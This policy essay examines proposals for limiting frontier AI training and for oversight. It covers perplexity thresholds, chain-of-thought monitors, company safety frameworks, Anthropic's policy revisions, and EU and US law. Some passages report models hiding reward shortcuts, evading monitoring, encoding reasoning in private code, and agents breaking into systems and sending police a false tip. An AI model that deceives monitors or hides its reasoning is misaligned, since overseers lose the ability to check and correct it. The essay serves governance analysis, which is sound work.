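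Neither November proposal sets the number at which developers must stop. Pachocki expects surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, and a cautious limit would lie above that range. The proposals also do not specify what the other measurements are, what counts as passing, or whether a developer waiting at the limit may keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that the November statement does not name an outside verifier.

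No one could yet check whether a developer has "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors". A checkable version might require a monitor that doesn't read the chain of thought to catch at least 95 of 100 planted sabotage attempts, on a test the monitor's builders haven't seen. But a developer could run this test only on models it already has, and the limit exists because the next model may behave differently. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), the AI policy writer Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume training. If he is right, a limit applied honestly would stop training indefinitely, and developers should know that before they sign.

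### Comparing perplexity between companies

Companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If the first company splits the text into 1,200 tokens, its loss per token is 0.75. If the second splits it into 1,500, its loss per token is 0.60. A rule that stops training when loss per token falls below 0.70 would then stop only the second company. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach an unadjusted limit first. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this problem.

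Choosing the text on which to measure loss is a harder problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. But each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare little beyond the slopes of the curves. A shared text would fix this only if it stayed secret, since a model trained on it would score far too well. An independent body could keep such a text and run the test on each company's computers.

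Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, has a more serious objection, that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces his figures, which set the loss of some OpenAI models against Anthropic's index of general capability:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
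| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all the progress between them.

Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies to scale up reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The evidence on rewards supports this worry, since models have learned to hide shortcuts during reinforcement learning. Stein-Perlman thinks a company could also easily manipulate the measurement by raising a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the company cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures are easier to game than perplexity, unless a company deliberately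 sabotages its score on a known text.

Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He and Pachocki work for competitors, and each has published a measure that his company already uses. But their proposals complement each other well, since perplexity could trigger a review before pretraining, and measures of capability and evasion could trigger others during reinforcement learning.

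### Reviewers with a stake in the run

The reviewers in OpenAI's guidelines all work for OpenAI. The chief scientist, whose own research a veto could delay, holds one of the vetoes, and a head or vice-president of research holds another. Suppose a safety case has a fatal flaw and each of three reviewers has a 50 per cent chance of noticing it and using a veto. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one uses a veto is 87.5 per cent. If they share the same information, deadlines and financial interest in the company, they may all miss the flaw together, and in the worst case the chance is only 50 per cent. Adding a fourth reviewer from the same management team would help little.

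The written dissent puts objections in front of every reviewer, which helps with shared information but not with shared incentives. A company could give one veto to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch and whom managers can't dismiss for using it. OpenAI would also open its safety cases to its board's safety and security committee and give auditors enough access to check them. Someone would then be more likely to discover a bad approval, though perhaps only after the run.

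Tying managers' performance reviews to safety could improve safety or undermine it. A manager who loses a bonus when a model misbehaves has a reason to prevent the misbehaviour, but also a reason to mislabel it. Reviews should therefore penalise concealing an incident more heavily than the incident itself.

### Why stopping gets harder

A training run can be hard to cancel even for a manager who isn't swayed by past spending, as people often are. Suppose a run costs $1 billion and the finished model will be worth $1.5 billion. Before it starts, the run is worth $500 million to the company. Once 90 per cent of the money is spent, finishing costs another $100 million, so finishing is then worth $1.4 billion. The same safety problem, with an expected cost of $1 billion, would justify cancelling the run at the start but not near the end.

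Pausing a run wastes much less than cancelling it, because engineers can resume from a saved copy and use the chips for something else in the meantime. Still, the best time to refuse is before a stage begins. OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run in August before it started, which was probably far easier than stopping it halfway.

A developer could build this into its schedule of decisions:

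- Reviewers decide before the developer fixes the architecture, again before reinforcement learning starts, and then each time the computing spent on reinforcement learning doubles.
- The developer writes down the tests and pass marks for each decision before the previous stage begins. A missing result counts as a failure.
- An approval covers only the stretch up to the next decision, and lapses sooner if an assumption behind it fails.
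- If reviewers lower a pass mark after seeing a result, the run waits until someone outside the company has read their reasons.

If reviewers decide whether a run may continue each time its reinforcement learning compute doubles, each new stretch uses as much compute as all the earlier ones together. Reviewers would never have to decide on a stage that was already nine-tenths complete, and a run that grew 64-fold would need only six decisions after the first.

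Competition can undo such a schedule, because a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. In November, OpenAI gave this as a reason for common limits. It had paused in September and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". When Anthropic paused reinforcement learning in August, it said it had no need to slow down while its own safeguards held. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom told Axios that the effort looked genuine, but that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

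## Who holds a developer to its requirements

Market pressure can lead a developer to end a pause and to drop the requirement that caused it. A developer whose model misses a pass mark can improve the model, stop the training run or lower the mark, and lowering the mark is usually the easiest option. Only the law and the developer's own procedure for changing its policies restrict it from doing so.

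### What three frameworks require before training

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework. All three contain much more about releasing a model than about training one.

| Developer | Before or during training | Before or at release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026 version) | Plans to log all critical development work and search the logs for problems; promises to delay development in two narrow situations | Publishes a risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones |
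| OpenAI (two frameworks) | Puts safeguards in place during development once a model reaches Critical capability | Tests the model, and doesn't release it while the remaining risk is too high |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | Tests regularly for dangerous capabilities; tightens security as a model reaches them; reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research | Reviews a safety case if the model has reached a dangerous level |

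Nearly everything in the middle column depends on what capabilities a model turns out to have. None of the frameworks limits a model's architecture or rewards before a training run starts. OpenAI's September guidelines come closer, but they apply only from reinforcement learning onward.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties, sorts loss-of-control risk into three tiers, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. A model in the second tier can, among other things, evade chain-of-thought monitoring. In the third, monitors can't reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI therefore treats poor monitorability as a danger to look for in a model it has already built.

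The most useful item for a training run is the "eyes on everything" plan in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic intends to collect logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles for its models. A search like this could have found the error that let scorers see reasoning text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already covers monitoring during training and a review before employees start using a model.

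### How Anthropic revised its promise

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, came closer to an oversight requirement written before training. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. Anthropic promised to define the tests and safeguards for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, and to do the same at each later level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

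| Version | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | An argument that a model is well below the danger thresholds replaces tests fixed in advance | Fixed tests may miss new risks, and the most accurate tests change often |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
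| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits only to the plans | If careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The safeguards remain open, and Anthropic "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on tests | Capabilities and methods are changing too fast |

Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

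Each reason is plausible. Fixed tests do go out of date, and Anthropic had trouble keeping to its own. In its 2024 review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area weren't designed to show the required safety margin. It promised better tracking and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

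The way Anthropic announced version 2.1 is harder to defend. The policy's changelog records that the company had decided not to keep the promise about the next level. The summary on its website describes "minor updates" and mentions the new commitment that replaced the promise, but not the promise itself. Someone who read only the website would have thought that Anthropic had added a commitment without removing one.

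The timing made this worse, because on 22 May 2025, seven weeks after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first model for which the old promise would have mattered. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of its policy so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model. The journalist Garrison Lovely accused the company of quietly backpedalling. In Anthropic's defence, version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, so the company had partly defined the next level.

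The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model was well below the danger thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the model's risks are contained, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched those competitors' safeguards.

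Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, where three companies are a few months apart and one has weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to the people under the most pressure to continue. Chris Painter of METR told TIME magazine in February 2026 that moving away from fixed thresholds could let danger build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

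Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but the firm doesn't judge the results.

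Softer promises can still influence a company. Anthropic now publishes goals with target dates that it doesn't treat as hard commitments, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one of them, on testing its own safeguards, almost three months early. Public goals work best when the company wants to reach them anyway, and are less effective when meeting them would delay a model.

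A notice period would make developers less tempted to rewrite their requirements. A developer could tighten a requirement immediately but would have to wait 90 days before loosening one, and could never loosen one for a training run already under way. If Anthropic had followed this rule in 2025, it couldn't have dropped its promise until 29 June, more than five weeks after releasing Claude Opus 4. It would have had to keep the promise, delay the model or publicly break the promise.

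### European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the nearest legal equivalent to an oversight requirement on design. Companies must design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under Article 12, the system must also record events automatically, and its provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

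A frontier model isn't a high-risk system in itself, so the duties on such systems usually apply only once a company builds the model into one. By then, the model's architecture is fixed.

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers under them since August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will use more than 10²⁵ operations in training, and it may learn this before training starts. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

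Under the code, before releasing a model, a developer should complete a full risk assessment, decide that the risks are acceptable and send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. The developer should also run lighter tests at chosen points during development, and continue only if the risks are acceptable. These checks apply during training, but the code mentions transparency into chains of thought only as an example of an emerging safeguard and doesn't set a minimum level of monitorability.

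The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, so a developer could dispute whether the rules cover a prototype that only its staff use. LawAI, a legal research institute, discusses a similar doubt about incident reports in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, because the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and not for the models inside them. It argues that courts should interpret the reporting duty according to its purpose, as the code also recommends. That is sensible, but a company deciding how to train its next model may not wait for a court to rule.

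### California and Congress

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The incidents they must report include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

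A developer could use this law to bind itself. If it wrote a limit on opaque serial depth into its framework, California's attorney general could fine it for exceeding the limit. But the developer could remove the limit, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also kept their most ambitious promises out of the documents they wrote for this law. OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and keeps the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go beyond its legal duties. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate document from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. This probably makes the stricter promises harder to enforce, even if it is a convenient way to organise the documents.

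A duty to report an incident doesn't guarantee that anyone can investigate it. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) points out that state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. A company could delete the checkpoints that would have shown when its model learned to deceive a monitor, and then report the deception.

Two other California bills from 2025 covered outside checks on AI. As introduced, SB 813 would let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection from injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill sets conditions for starting a training run, although a certifier under SB 813 could.

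US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives its full name as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, and describes it as the frontier oversight part of a 269-page draft. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

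CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state bills and international rules repeatedly use the same few measures, including safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment. These measures require a developer to describe how it manages risk but let it decide what properties a model must have. ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes a stricter scheme in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The federal government would set binding safety standards, and developers would disclose measurable facts about how people oversee automated AI research. Developers would have four business days to report a material change, compared with 30 days in California.

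### Amodei's proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay their deployment (Quartz, 2026). By the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to be able to block training as well.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend on the choices developers make, including how carefully they train a model and how well they can look inside it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the laws he proposes:

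- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test every frontier model. The government could block releases, internal use and training that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
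- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- The law would limit how fast capabilities could advance across the industry.

Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that a company couldn't train or deploy a model past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improved to match.

These proposals apply to training more directly than any law now in force. A risk assessment at the start of training would still come after the developer had chosen an architecture, but before it had spent most of the money. To protect oversight, the assessment should cover the model's planned depth, the reward rules and the pass marks for monitoring, as well as biological and cyber risks.

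Amodei doesn't want the public to rely on companies' promises, including his own company's, because a single defector could put everyone at risk. He recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to improve later ones, but according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait only 14. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Parekh reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them when it likes.

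Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposals specified the overriding of state law far more fully than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors that the scheme needs to work. A weak federal standard that overrode state law could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

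Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate on safety.

### Hidden reasoning and legal accountability

O'Keefe and Winter make a different case for binding rules, based on what happens after an AI agent does harm. They wrote after a summer in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into outside systems. Anthropic's agents also sent a false tip to a real police department. O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers mustn't give up scrutiny to gain capability.

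If an AI agent sends the police a false tip, investigators need to know whether it lied or made a mistake, as they would with a person. A lie suggests that training has taught the model to deceive, while a mistake may only mean that it misread its task. The agent's written reasoning may settle the question if it is candid. If the agent didn't write down its reasoning, investigators might never learn why it sent the tip.

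A developer that can't read its model's reasoning might face less legal risk. Someone who sues for negligence usually has to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care, and the developer can argue that it had no warning because the reasoning was hidden. An oversight requirement written before training weakens that defence, because a claimant can show that the developer knew what it needed to see and built a model that didn't allow it. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against writing such a requirement, which is a good reason to make one legally mandatory.

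*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. If lawmakers adopted this proposal, courts would need more evidence, because many offences depend on what the offender knew or intended, and courts would need some way to establish this for an agent.

### Fixed rules or supervisors with discretion

Under a fixed rule, a developer knows in advance what will pass, but a determined developer can often satisfy the wording and defeat the purpose. The main alternative is supervision, in which officials get wide access to a company's information and decide for themselves what to investigate and what to demand.

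Banks already work under supervisors who can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Each team stayed long enough to learn how its bank worked, and could ask how an executive had become comfortable with a particular decision. According to Parekh, Amodei's embedded evaluators follow this model.

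An AI supervisor could ask the same question about an architecture. Suppose a developer meets a depth limit by passing its model's internal states through English text that works as a private code. An inspector with only a checklist might have to approve the design, but a supervisor could object that nobody can follow the reasoning. A supervisor can also act between releases, when a company's staff may already be using a dangerous model to work on the company's code. The cost would be manageable because only three to six American companies work at the frontier. A team of 20 for each company would require at most 120 people, and a levy on the companies could pay for them.

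The comparison with banking is weakest on measurement, because bank supervisors have agreed ways to estimate losses but nobody has an agreed measure of how safe a frontier model is. This counts against rigid pass marks, but it also leaves a supervisor with little evidence for refusing a training run that a company says is safe. The most practical arrangement would use fixed rules where engineers can check compliance exactly, such as for logs and scorer inputs, and leave exceptions and pass marks to a supervisor who must publish reasons.

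### Capture, outdated rules and competition

Supervisors with discretion can use it to go easy on a company. Some hope to work there later for far more money, and others come to share the outlook of the people they see every day. The risk would be high in AI, where companies employ most of the experts and pay them much more than a government can. Cohen told Stanton that there must be AI expertise "not owned by AI companies". Rotating staff and banning supervisors from moving straight into the industry would help, but would also make it harder to recruit people who understand the models and to keep them long enough to know a company well.

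Regulation can also favour the companies that help write it. Anthropic is asking for laws that require things it already does, such as hosting evaluators, and its smaller rivals may find these more expensive. Lawmakers have tried to protect small companies by exempting those with less than $500 million in revenue, but Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether this spares them the burden. Amodei's self-interest is a good reason for someone else to draft the details, though it doesn't make his proposals wrong.

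Fixed rules can preserve the assumptions of the year they were written, as their critics say. In 2025 some researchers argued that pretraining was running out of good data, and that laws built around large pretraining runs would soon miss the most important advances. Since early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast as before. Lawmakers who had stopped watching pretraining on that advice would have regretted it within about a year. Expiry dates would reduce this risk. For example, a depth limit could lapse after two years unless a regulator renewed it with current evidence, while the duty to keep records stayed in force.

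Companies are most persuaded by the objection that developers who follow the rules will lose ground to those who don't. Anthropic gives this as its reason for not promising to pause alone, and Amodei gives it as his reason for wanting a law. A national law would cover American rivals but not Chinese ones. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 90-day wait that held a company back by the full 90 days would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting China's access to chips and data centres and by guarding model weights against theft.

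How far a developer would fall behind its competitors depends on the requirement. A developer that saved checkpoints and kept reasoning text away from scorers would hardly fall behind a Chinese rival that did neither. A strict limit on depth might one day require several times as much computing power for the same performance. Competition is therefore a serious argument against imposing that limit on American companies alone, but it is a poor reason not to keep logs.
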